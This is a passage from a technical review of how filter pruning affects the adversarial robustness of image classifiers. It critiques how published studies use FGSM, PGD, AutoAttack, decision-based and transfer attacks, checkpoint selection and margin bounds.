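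Starting from a random point would let some values reach the edge of the budget, but Zhong and colleagues don't say whether their attack did this. They also don't say how they scaled the images, which could matter more. Many programs normalise colour values before classification by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that adds a perturbation of 8/255 after this step changes the original colours by only about 2/255. If their attack worked this way, it would help explain why the networks kept so much of their accuracy.

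Their data also show directly that FGSM missed perturbations. The ResNet-110 pruned with SFP kept 53.62% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1, but 52.57% under three-step PGD with less than a third of the perturbation budget. If both attacks used the same scale, FGSM's larger budget allowed every perturbation that PGD found.

### One pruned network, several checkpoints

Zhong and colleagues report up to three checkpoints for each method, the one with the best clean accuracy and the most accurate one under FGSM at each of two perturbation budgets. The table shows ResNet-32 pruned with L1Norm-B and with TMI-GKP, which deletes groups of kernels instead of whole filters.

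| ResNet-32 | Checkpoint | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | – | 92.80% | 71.93% | 31.35% | 35.40% |
| TMI-GKP | Best clean | 92.99% | 69.15% | 19.59% | 28.09% |
| TMI-GKP | Best at ε = 0.01 | 92.03% | 70.61% | 15.85% | 29.44% |
| TMI-GKP | Best at ε = 0.1 | 92.77% | 69.90% | 30.51% | 32.05% |
| L1Norm-B | Best clean | 91.58% | 67.04% | 25.24% | 28.91% |
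| L1Norm-B | Best at ε = 0.01 | 91.03% | 71.59% | 29.11% | 35.20% |
| L1Norm-B | Best at ε = 0.1 | 90.59% | 69.67% | 34.62% | 34.02% |

For TMI-GKP, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 ranges from 15.85% to 30.51% across checkpoints, although clean accuracy varies by less than a point. For L1Norm-B, pruning seems to lower accuracy under attack by 6 points or raise it by 3, depending on the checkpoint. The spread can be just as wide for filter pruning. After heavier pruning with L1Norm-A, ResNet-56 checkpoints scored between 24.68% and 39.83%, compared with 39.64% for the unpruned network.

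Much of this variation seems to be in M. The three TMI-GKP checkpoints differ by almost 15 points under FGSM at ε = 0.1 but by only 4 under PGD, and the checkpoint that did best at ε = 0.01 did worst at ε = 0.1. Small changes during fine-tuning apparently affect how well FGSM's single long step works far more than they affect the model's resistance to PGD's several short steps.

Zhong and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each test, a practice they call a "superscore". They consider it fair because no single test matters most, but they warn that the bars for one method in their charts may come from different checkpoints. Such a chart can show a combination of strengths that no single network has.

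Selecting the best checkpoint also favours pruned networks over the original, which has only one set of results. Suppose that accuracy under attack varies randomly between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 10 independent checkpoints would then beat the average by about 4.6 points, and the best of 100 by about 7.5. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the real advantage is smaller. Most of the one-shot methods can benefit because they can supply a checkpoint from every epoch of fine-tuning. SFP produces a finished network only at the end, so this kind of selection cannot explain its good results on CIFAR-10.

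Reporting only the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy avoids choosing by the attack's results, but it still relies on one checkpoint when those results vary widely between checkpoints. Averaging the results over the last several checkpoints would give a steadier estimate, as long as the researchers do the same for the original network.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Chance also enters through the choice of test images. If a network's true accuracy under attack is p and a study tests n images, the standard error is

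SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 points for the 256 images that Merkle and colleagues used for ResNet-18, 1.6 points for the 1,000 they used for their other networks, and 0.5 points for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of 256 images, it is 4.4 points. The gains they report for ResNet-18 at low compression rates are at most 3.36 points, which would be smaller than that error. They averaged over five training runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training. But if they tested every run on the same 256 images, averaging doesn't reduce the error from the choice of images.

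When both networks face the same images, though, this calculation is too pessimistic. An image that is easy for one network is usually easy for the other, so much of the luck cancels out. A paired comparison uses only the images on which the two networks differ. If b is the number that only the pruned network classifies correctly under attack and c the number that only the original does, then

difference = (b − c) / n

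SE ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the original network classifies 128 of 256 attacked images correctly and the pruned network classifies 138 correctly, a gain of 3.9 points. If the networks were tested on separate sets of images, that gain is less than one standard error. If they were tested on the same images and their results differed on only 20, with the pruned network right on 15 and the original right on 5, the standard error is 1.7 points. If pruning made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time.

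Neither more images nor pairing reduces the variation between training runs. With 10,000 test images, a sampling error of half a point is small beside a spread of 15 points between checkpoints. If results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one original network and one independently trained pruned network has a standard error of 4.2 points. Averaging over five of each reduces it to 1.9 points.

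### What a sound test needs

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make evaluations less dependent on the researcher's choice of settings. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
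- Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The second attack's loss addresses saturation. In its basic form, for an image that the network still classifies correctly, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. If these are 10, 6 and 2, the loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if all the scores are a hundred times larger. Changing the loss made more difference than improving the steps. Across 43 networks, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.00%, and with the basic form of the new loss it left 48.53%.

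AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. This is stricter than reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks can succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and the four together reduced it to 29.35%.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to about 50 networks from published defenses. All but one had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one. It is still popular, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper about privacy attacks, used it at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images per network. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) re-evaluated methods designed to keep networks robust during pruning, a different task from pruning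 a standard network.

AutoAttack at 8/255 would reduce the accuracy of standard networks to near zero both before and after pruning, so a pruning study also needs to test several smaller budgets. Alternatively, it can use attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which give a distance for every image instead of a pass or fail. The study can then compare the median distance before and after pruning, or count the images for which the distance fell. These distances are only upper limits on the margins, so it is best to run several such attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image.

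Carlini and colleagues suggest checks that would expose many weak evaluations. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't make an attack noticeably more successful. PGD should do better than FGSM, and gradient-free attacks should rarely succeed where gradient-based ones fail. With a large enough perturbation budget, accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing. The code also needs checking. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a published defense that appeared robust because of a bug in its evaluation code. Changing one line reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

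Merkle and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements, with attacks in three norms, four budgets per norm and five training runs. The study's main weakness is the small number of images for ResNet-18. Zhong and colleagues test the widest range of filter-pruning methods but use the weakest version of PGD. They offer their saved networks, so another team could attack them with AutoAttack at budgets of 1/255 or 2/255 without pruning or training anything.

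## Attacks that see only labels, and attacks carried over from the original network

FGSM and PGD use the gradients of the network they attack, so a pruned network can look robust simply because its gradients have become less useful. Attacks that don't use the pruned network's gradients can be used to check for this. They include decision-based attacks, transfer attacks, and score-based attacks, which use the network's score for each class.

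A decision-based attack, which sees only labels, is a good check because gradient masking often leaves the labels unchanged. For example, when very large scores make the gradients vanish, the attack still makes the same moves and ends at the same distance from the original image.

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed this with networks trained by defensive distillation, which teaches a network to copy another network's softened probabilities and leaves the copy with very large scores. FGSM failed against the distilled networks, but the researchers' own attack, which used only labels, fooled them with median perturbations about 8% larger than for standard networks on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The distilled networks were therefore at most slightly harder to fool, and much less robust than the FGSM results suggested.

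### Searching with labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack starts with an image outside the original image's class and moves it toward the original, whereas most attacks start at the original. It first draws images of random noise until the network mislabels one. It then takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small step toward the original. If the network still gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back and tries another random step. The image moves along the decision boundary and gradually approaches the original.

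The attack adjusts its step lengths as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original image.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and about a third smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million classifications by the network for each attacked image, while DeepFool needed 7 classifications and 37 gradient computations.

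Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by learning from the failed steps as well as the successful ones. Their attack also starts with a misclassified image. It moves this image toward the original and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes, until it is very close to the boundary. Next it estimates which way the boundary faces. It tries B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and moves a tiny distance along each. It records φ = +1 if the network gives a wrong label there and φ = −1 if it gives the right one, then computes

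v = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B

Directions that lead into the wrong class count positively, and those that lead back count negatively. The random parts tend to cancel out, so v points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the wrong class. The attack takes a step along v, halving the step if necessary until the network gives a wrong label, and then moves back toward the original image until it reaches the boundary. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the last one. The first round uses 100 random directions, and later rounds use more.

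### How distance depends on the number of queries

Both attacks return a misclassified image, and its distance from the original is an upper limit on the margin, since a longer search may find a closer image. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, using an unpruned 20-layer ResNet. The table gives the median distances. The ℓ2 distances use colour values from 0 to 1.

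| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 32.4/255 | 5.9/255 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 26.8/255 | 2.0/255 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.8/255 | 1.3/255 |

The same network's apparent median ℓ2 margin ranges from 2.78 to 0.13, depending on the attack and the query limit. A distance reported without them is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

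Going by the last figure in the table, at least half of the images had an ℓ∞ margin of about 1.3/255 or less. This makes it more likely that FGSM at 8/255 overstated the robustness of Jordao and Pedrini's ResNet-56.

Giving both networks the same number of queries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose pruning leaves every margin unchanged but makes the boundary more irregular, so that HopSkipJump needs 20,000 queries to get as close as it previously got with 5,000. At a limit of 5,000 queries, the pruned network would look more robust. A careful study would therefore repeat the search from several starting points, report the median distance at several query limits, and raise the limit until the median levels off for both networks.

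Such a study would take a manageable amount of computation on CIFAR-10. Attacking 1,000 images with 20,000 queries each takes 20 million classifications, as many as running all 50,000 training images through the network 400 times. Fine-tuning for 200 epochs probably takes more computation, because training also computes gradients.

### What gradient-free attacks have found

No published study seems to have used the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump on a ResNet before and after filter pruning. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* lists neither attack for its eight pruning studies. Merkle and colleagues used the Brendel–Bethge attack, but it relies on gradients. It is therefore an open question whether filter pruning changes the distances that a decision-based attack finds on a ResNet.

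The nearest evidence on ResNets comes from score-based attacks. Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), in *BreakingBED*, pruned channels from a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, which removed about half of its operations and a quarter of its parameters. They then used GenAttack, which imitates natural selection. It starts with several noisy copies of an image, ranks them by the network's scores, and combines and randomly alters the best ones to make the next generation. The aim is to make the network choose a particular wrong class. These are the results after 200 generations with six copies of each image:

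| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Still correct, ε = 8/255 | Given the attacker's class, ε = 8/255 | Still correct, ε = 12/255 | Given the attacker's class, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 69.00% | 16.41% | 14.52% | 10.24% | 22.44% |
| Pruned | 67.62% | 12.34% | 12.82% | 7.33% | 20.25% |

The pruned network classified fewer images correctly at both budgets. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of this, because its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 18% of its clean accuracy, compared with 24% for the original. But GenAttack reached its chosen class slightly less often on the pruned network. Pruning seems to have made it easier to cause a misclassification, but not to force a particular wrong class.

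The gradient-based tests in the same study are consistent with the first measure. Under FGSM at 2/255, the unpruned ResNet-18 had 12.82% accuracy and the pruned one had 11.18%. On CIFAR-10, Vemparala and colleagues found that pruned versions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 did worse than the originals under PGD with a budget of 2/255. Since the pruned ResNet-18 was less accurate than the unpruned one under attacks both with and without gradients, a change in its gradients is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, GenAttack still depends on the network's scores, so saturated outputs could interfere with it, while the Boundary Attack avoids this problem because it uses only labels.

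Wang and colleagues used an attack devised by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that needs only labels from the target, but they used it on a much smaller network. The attacker creates artificial images, labels them with the target network, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then computes perturbations from the substitute's gradients and tries them on the target. This method combines label queries with a transfer attack, and it doesn't measure a distance to the boundary.

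The target was the three-layer MNIST network from the 2018 study. Its accuracy under this attack was 59.6% before pruning and 52.6% after filter pruning had removed 75% of its parameters. This 7-point loss is much smaller than the 17.5-point loss under FGSM at a budget of 0.1.

The difference between the attacks is even larger for unstructured pruning. With 98% of its weights removed, the network lost 23.2 points under FGSM but only 0.4 under the substitute attack. Much of the FGSM loss may therefore reflect how well a single gradient step works on that network, or the substitute may have been a poor copy of it. Wang and colleagues don't give the budget for the substitute attack or say whether they trained a new substitute for each target, and they don't report a substitute attack on their wide ResNet.

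### Images computed on the original network

Transfer attacks matter in practice because many pruned networks are made from public ones. An attacker who can't inspect the pruned network on a phone may be able to download the original and use it to compute perturbations that might also fool the pruned version.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues pruned 10% to 50% of the filters from ResNet-50 and three other architectures, ranking filters by ℓ1 norm, ℓ2 norm or distance from the geometric median. They then tested the pruned networks on images from seven attacks, all computed on unpruned networks. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 ranking.

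| Filters removed | Clean images | Carlini–Wagner images | DeepFool images | FGSM images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.4% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 39.7% | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 82.0% | 72.7% | 40.4% | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 33.8% | 13.0% | 8.3% |

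The researchers conclude that filter pruning does not undermine robustness. The PGD results give little support for this, because the attack budget was very large, at 0.3, or about 77/255. Every network scored below the 10% expected from guessing, so pruning could hardly lower accuracy further. The FGSM budget was also very large, at 51/255, and under that attack all the pruned networks scored between 1.8 and 3.5 points below the original.

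The Carlini–Wagner images are more informative. Accuracy on them and clean accuracy both vary by 12 points across the table, but the drop from clean accuracy stays between 9.2 and 10.0 points at every pruning ratio. Pruning therefore had almost no effect on how much these images reduced accuracy. However, this is a mild test, because Carlini–Wagner images barely cross the source network's decision boundary and so often fail to cross another network's.

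Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about pruning. The original networks were trained for only 10 epochs, which is why ResNet-50 classified just 78.1% of clean images correctly, while the pruned networks were trained further. Vora and colleagues also describe the attacker as training a separate copy of the original network. If they computed the adversarial images on that copy, even the unpruned network was tested on transferred images, and the table includes no direct attack on any network.

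They also tested adversarial images computed on other architectures. The unpruned ResNet-50 correctly classified 18.3% of FGSM images computed on a DenseNet-121, and the pruned versions correctly classified between 17.0% and 19.1%, with no clear trend as pruning increased.

### Two networks that resist each other's images

Jordao and Pedrini found a larger effect with FGSM at 8/255. They computed images on four networks and tried each set on all four. In their table, each row is the source network, on which they computed the images, and each column is the target. The reverse reading would contradict their text, which says that MobileNetV2 is the one source for which pruning the target doesn't help. These are the results with ResNet-56 as the target:

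| Source of the FGSM images | Accuracy of original ResNet-56 | Accuracy of pruned ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-56 | 21.60% | 32.73% |
| Pruned ResNet-56 | 33.91% | 25.28% |
| Original MobileNetV2 | 70.28% | 70.25% |
| Pruned MobileNetV2 | 69.69% | 70.01% |

On adversarial images computed on the original ResNet-56, the pruned network scored 11 points higher than the original. On images computed on the pruned network, the original scored almost 9 points higher. Jordao and Pedrini take the first result as further evidence that pruning makes networks more robust. But each network did better on images tailored to the other, so neither result shows which network has the larger margin.

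Adversarial images generated from MobileNetV2 allow a more neutral comparison because they were tailored to neither ResNet. The original and pruned ResNet-56 differed by 0.03 points on images from the original MobileNetV2 and by 0.32 points on images from the pruned one. Pruning therefore gave ResNet-56 no real advantage against images from an outside network. The remaining evidence of a benefit is the smaller gain when each ResNet was tested on images generated from it.

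The table also shows that the pruned network kept much of the original's vulnerability. It misclassified about two-thirds of the adversarial images computed on the original ResNet-56, but only about 30% of those computed on MobileNetV2, an unrelated network. For an attacker, the original is therefore a much better stand-in for the pruned network.

### Why a transferred image can fail

Two linear classifiers show how a network can resist transferred images without having a larger margin. The shortest way across the first classifier's boundary runs at right angles to it. If the second boundary is tilted by an angle θ relative to the first, a perturbation of length ε in that direction brings the image only ε × cos θ closer to the second boundary. With a margin of m for the second classifier, the transferred perturbation succeeds only if

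ε × cos θ > m

A direct attack on the second classifier needs only ε > m.

Suppose an image has a margin of 1 in the original classifier and 0.8 in the pruned one, and the boundaries are 60° apart. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can fool either classifier by attacking it directly. But a perturbation computed on the original moves the image only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 toward the pruned classifier's boundary, less than the 0.8 needed to reach it. The transferred attack therefore fails, even though the pruned classifier's margin is 20% smaller.

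*AERIAL*, the 2026 study of networks that classify brain signals, found a milder version of this effect in real networks. Removing half of the individual weights from a network called EEGNet left its accuracy under direct PGD almost unchanged, at 23.60% compared with 22.83% before. The study measured transfer by

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

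where all three accuracies belong to the target, and a value of 1 means that transferred images do as much damage as direct ones. The efficiency was 0.963 from the original to the pruned network and 0.928 in the other direction. Reducing the precision of the network's numbers to 8 bits, another way of compressing it, left both values above 0.99.

The gradients of the original and pruned EEGNet also pointed in slightly different directions, with an average cosine of 0.921. At that cosine, a transferred perturbation in the linear example would have to be about 9% longer than a direct one. The loss of transfer appeared for all nine people in the study, but its link to the gradients was not consistent from person to person. The researchers don't claim that the results apply to structured pruning, which includes filter pruning.

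A pruning method can also greatly increase resistance to transferred attacks without protecting much against direct ones. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, removed the individual weights that contributed most to errors on attacked images. They tested ResNet-20 and three other architectures at compression rates from 2 to 32, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. When they ranked weights across the whole network, the pruned networks' accuracy on attack images computed on the original networks was never far below their accuracy on clean images. But PGD computed on the pruned networks themselves still lowered accuracy so much that the researchers don't consider the method a defense.

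Even the resistance to transfer may be weaker for attacks on new images. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used attacked training images both to choose which weights to remove and to measure transfer, and they describe the result as higher accuracy on a known set of such images.

Attacks usually transfer somewhat less well as conventional pruning removes more weights. In the same study, the pruned network's accuracy on images attacked using the original network typically rose with the compression rate, then fell as the pruned network became unable to classify anything. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, describes an earlier study in which attacked images transferred between original and compressed networks, though marginally less well at higher compression. Universal perturbations are single patterns meant to fool a network on many images, and *Robustness and Transferability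 of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) reports only limited transfer of them between full and pruned networks. Its pruning methods included soft filter pruning (SFP), and its results differed between CIFAR-10 and pictures of house numbers.

A transferred image that fools the pruned network within the budget still shows that the network's margin for that image is smaller than the budget. If transferred images fooled the pruned network more often than images computed on it directly, its gradients would probably be a poor guide for the direct attack. Jordao and Pedrini's results show no sign of this, since the pruned ResNet-56 did worst on the images computed on it. But averages can hide individual images on which only the transferred attack worked, so it is best to count an image as fooled if either attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

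## Does deleting filters shrink the margin, or does retraining?

Most studies attack a pruned network only after fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether deletion or retraining changed its response to the attack. Simple mathematics shows how each step could affect the margin, and a few experiments partly separate the two effects.

### The logit gap and its sensitivity

Guo and colleagues based their case for sparse networks on a lower limit on the margin. A short derivation shows where such a limit comes from. Let g(x) be the logit gap, the true class's lead over the next-highest score, and let K be a Lipschitz constant of the gap, so that for any two images x and x′

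|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖₂

A perturbation r that changes the label must bring the gap from g(x) down to zero or below. But it can lower the gap by at most K · ‖r‖₂. So K · ‖r‖₂ must be at least g(x), which means that

margin ≥ g(x) / K

Suppose an image has a gap of 4 and the network has a constant of 10, so the guaranteed margin is 0.4. If pruning lowers the constant to 8 and the gap to 2.4, the guaranteed margin falls to 0.3. The guaranteed margin grows only if the constant falls by a larger proportion than the gap.

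The real margin may be far larger than the guaranteed one, and the two may even move in opposite directions.

### Why deletion looks harmless

One argument suggests that deleting filters can only make a network less sensitive. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and each filter supplies a block of rows, one for every position where it is applied. The operator norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. For an input v of length 1,

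‖Wv‖₂² = (w₁·v)² + (w₂·v)² + … + (w_m·v)²

where w₁ to w_m are the rows. Deleting a filter removes some of these squares. Since no square is negative, the sum can't rise for any v, and neither can the norm. The next layer loses the matching columns. This has the same effect as allowing only inputs with zeros in those places, so its norm can't rise either.

In a plain network, the step that sets negative values to zero never increases the difference between two inputs. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

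‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂

and the logit gap, which is a difference between two scores, has one of at most √2 times this product. Deleting filters can't raise any of the factors, so it can't raise the product.

This argument works for deleting whole filters but not for zeroing individual weights. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a norm of about 1.41. Setting the −1 to zero raises the norm to about 1.62, because the rows are no longer orthogonal.

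*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, the 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by using cruder measures of each layer. One is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, which can't rise when a weight becomes zero. The paper's theorem concerns networks that choose actions, such as the movements of a simulated robot, while an attacker alters what they observe. It states that

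reward lost to the attack ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, α depends on the size of the rewards and how far ahead they count, and c depends on how the network chooses actions. L̃ is the product of the layers' measures and the Lipschitz constants of the steps between layers. Setting weights to zero can't raise L̃, so it can't worsen this limit.

The theorem assumes a plain feedforward network and compares its weights immediately before and after pruning. The researchers note that further training can make the weights larger again, and that pruning may not improve a tighter bound based on the network's behaviour near a particular input. They leave convolutional networks and the removal of whole channels to future work.

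This setting also favours pruning more than classification does. If every weight is zero, the network's output doesn't depend on its observations, so the attack has no effect. Under the theorem, this counts as perfect robustness even if the robot walks badly. In a classifier, setting every weight to zero would also remove the logit gap that separates the right class from the others.

The paper's experiments show that a better limit doesn't guarantee better performance. On a simulated two-legged walker, performance under attack rose at first but collapsed once pruning passed 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the reward lost to the attack and allows performance without an attack to fall as well.

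### How deletion can still do harm

Even in a plain classifier, a smaller product of norms doesn't guarantee a less sensitive network. Suppose two filters respond almost identically to some feature of the image. If the feature has strength u, which is never negative, the first filter outputs h₁ = u and the second outputs h₂ = 0.9u. The next layer gives them weights of −5 and +5, so they nearly cancel:

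g = 3 − 5h₁ + 5h₂ = 3 − 0.5u

Deleting the second filter ends the cancellation and leaves g = 3 − 5u. For an image with u = 0.1, the results are as follows:

| | Both filters | Second filter deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 2.95 | 2.5 |
| Product of norms | 9.5 | 5 |
| Margin guaranteed by the product | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Actual sensitivity to u | 0.5 | 5 |
| Actual margin | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The guaranteed margin rises by more than half, but the actual margin falls by more than 90%. The gap barely changes, so these changes might not show up in clean accuracy.

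The product is misleading here because using it means assuming that each layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* calls this assumption overly pessimistic for real networks. In the example, the first layer's outputs always have the proportions 1 to 0.9, but the second layer responds most to inputs with the proportions 1 to −1. These directions are almost at right angles, so the product greatly overstates the original network's sensitivity.

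Common pruning criteria could easily choose such a filter. The second filter has slightly smaller weights than the first, so an ℓ1 ranking would remove it first. Methods that look for redundant filters would also tend to pick one of the pair. Changing the first filter's outgoing weight from −5 to −0.5 would restore the original function exactly. Fine-tuning might find the same correction, in which case retraining would repair the harm that deletion caused.

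Deleting both filters would leave g = 3, which doesn't depend on u. So the effect of removing many filters is not simply the sum of the effects of removing each one.

### Shortcuts and batch normalization

The shortcut in a residual block adds the input x to F(x), the output of the block's layers. If F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the block has one of at most 1 + L. Deleting filters inside the block can lower L, but the shortcut still contributes 1 to this bound.

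ResNet-56 has 27 blocks, so if L is 0.5 in every block, the combined limit is 1.5²⁷, or about 57,000. Lowering L to 0.4 reduces the limit to about 8,800, which raises the guaranteed margin for an image with a logit gap of 4 from about 0.00007 to 0.00045. Chen and colleagues' attack needed a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.13 to fool a 20-layer ResNet, so we can learn almost nothing about actual margins from either guarantee.

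The residual branch F can also cancel part of what the shortcut carries. If F(x) = −0.5x for changes in some direction, the block halves those changes. If pruning removes the filters responsible, the shortcut passes the changes on at full size. The upper limit on the block's amplification falls from 1.5 to 1, but its actual response in that direction doubles from 0.5 to 1.

However, the shortcut can protect the logit gap, because it still carries a block's input to later layers when a filter inside the block is deleted. Jordao and Pedrini cite earlier work in which residual networks lost hardly any accuracy after some layers were removed, unlike plain networks such as VGG. A ResNet may therefore keep more of its gap after deletion than a plain network, but this doesn't limit how sensitive the gap becomes.

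Batch normalization matters mainly once retraining begins. ResNets use it after each convolution to keep channels on a similar scale. For a channel with value h, it computes

output = γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. During testing, the network uses stored values of μ and σ, so batch normalization simply rescales and shifts the channel. The deletion argument still works if one includes the factor γ/σ in each layer's matrix and leaves the stored values alone. However, the channels in the next layer now receive different inputs, so their stored means may be wrong, which can reduce the logit gap.

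Once fine-tuning updates these values, the argument no longer holds. Suppose a channel combines two incoming channels with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, has a standard deviation of 2, and has γ = 1. Its greatest response to a change of length 1 in those inputs is √(0.6² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.5. If pruning deletes the input with weight 0.6, and that input supplied most of the variation, the standard deviation might fall to 1. The greatest response would then be 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, an increase of 60%, even though a weight has been removed.

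### Removing one filter at a time

Jordao and Pedrini tested deleting filters without retraining. They removed one filter at a time, measured accuracy on clean images and under attack, and restored the filter before removing the next. They counted the filters whose removal raised accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy by more than a set amount.

| Accuracy that had to rise | No loss of clean accuracy | Clean loss of up to one point |
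|---|---|---|
| Under FGSM | 8.04% of filters | 80.36% of filters |
| With the middle of the image covered | 3.07% of filters | 39.88% of filters |

The FGSM percentages fit ResNet-56, which has 1,008 filters in the first layers of its blocks. They would correspond to 81 and 810 filters.

The jump from 8.04% to 80.36% reflects how strict the first condition is. On 10,000 test images, one additional mistake lowers clean accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and disqualifies a filter. Most of the deletions that helped against FGSM evidently lowered clean accuracy slightly.

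If removing a filter changed FGSM accuracy at random, about half of the removals would raise it, so the 80.36% figure is evidence that deletion alone tends to help against this attack. The figure doesn't measure the size of the benefit, because a gain of one image counts as much as a gain of several points. All the comparisons use the same original network, so the pattern could be peculiar to that network. FGSM at 8/255 also misses many successful perturbations on standard networks, so accuracy under FGSM could rise without any increase in the margins.

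By contrast, removing any single layer either lowered clean accuracy or failed to improve accuracy under FGSM. Even with a one-point loss in clean accuracy allowed, fewer than 20% of the layers could be removed to improve accuracy under any of the attacks.

These results make it hard to accept a general claim in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* that omitting retraining strongly weakens robustness. The review bases this claim partly on the fact that both of the favourable pruning studies it compares used retraining, but Wang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues also retrained their networks and often found large losses. Retraining may be necessary after heavy pruning to keep clean accuracy from collapsing, but it doesn't guarantee a robust network.

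### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Another way to separate the two steps is to train a network with the pruned network's shape from scratch. If it is as robust as the pruned, fine-tuned network, that robustness doesn't depend on deleting trained filters or on extra epochs of fine-tuning.

Jordao and Pedrini tried this with their pruned ResNet-56, training only on clean images. The table shows changes in percentage points from the unpruned network.

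| Starting weights and training | FGSM | Occlusion | Blur, contrast and similar changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving trained weights, fine-tuned | +3.68 | +2.76 | +1.58 |
| New random weights, as many epochs as the original | +3.64 | −0.71 | +1.25 |
| New random weights, twice as many epochs | +1.64 | −0.60 | +1.72 |
| The original network's weights from epoch 50 | +1.40 | −5.41 | +1.13 |

Fine-tuning had the best average and the highest clean accuracy, though it led on clean images by only 0.01 to 0.69 points. Under FGSM, it performed almost identically to a network trained from new random weights for the original number of epochs. That network had no inherited filters or extra epochs, so neither seems necessary for the gain.

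A slightly narrower ResNet-56 may be harder to attack with FGSM. Or, as with the five pruning criteria, the original network may by chance have been unusually easy to attack. Training several full-width networks from different random weights would distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any.

The two networks that started from random weights had the same shape and differed only in how long they trained, yet their results under FGSM were 2 points apart. This is more than half of the gain that Jordao and Pedrini attribute to pruning. The difference could come from longer training or just from variation between runs, and this uncertainty also makes it hard to rank the four procedures.

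The benefit of fine-tuning is clearest for occlusion, where it was the only procedure that helped, but that test reveals little about the margin.

Zhong and colleagues' results for OTOv2 suggest that the training procedure can matter much more. On ResNet-56, the version that pruned after ordinary training did almost 17 points better under FGSM at ε = 0.1 than the version that trained from scratch, though each version has only one result.

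### Is fine-tuning more important than the choice of filters?

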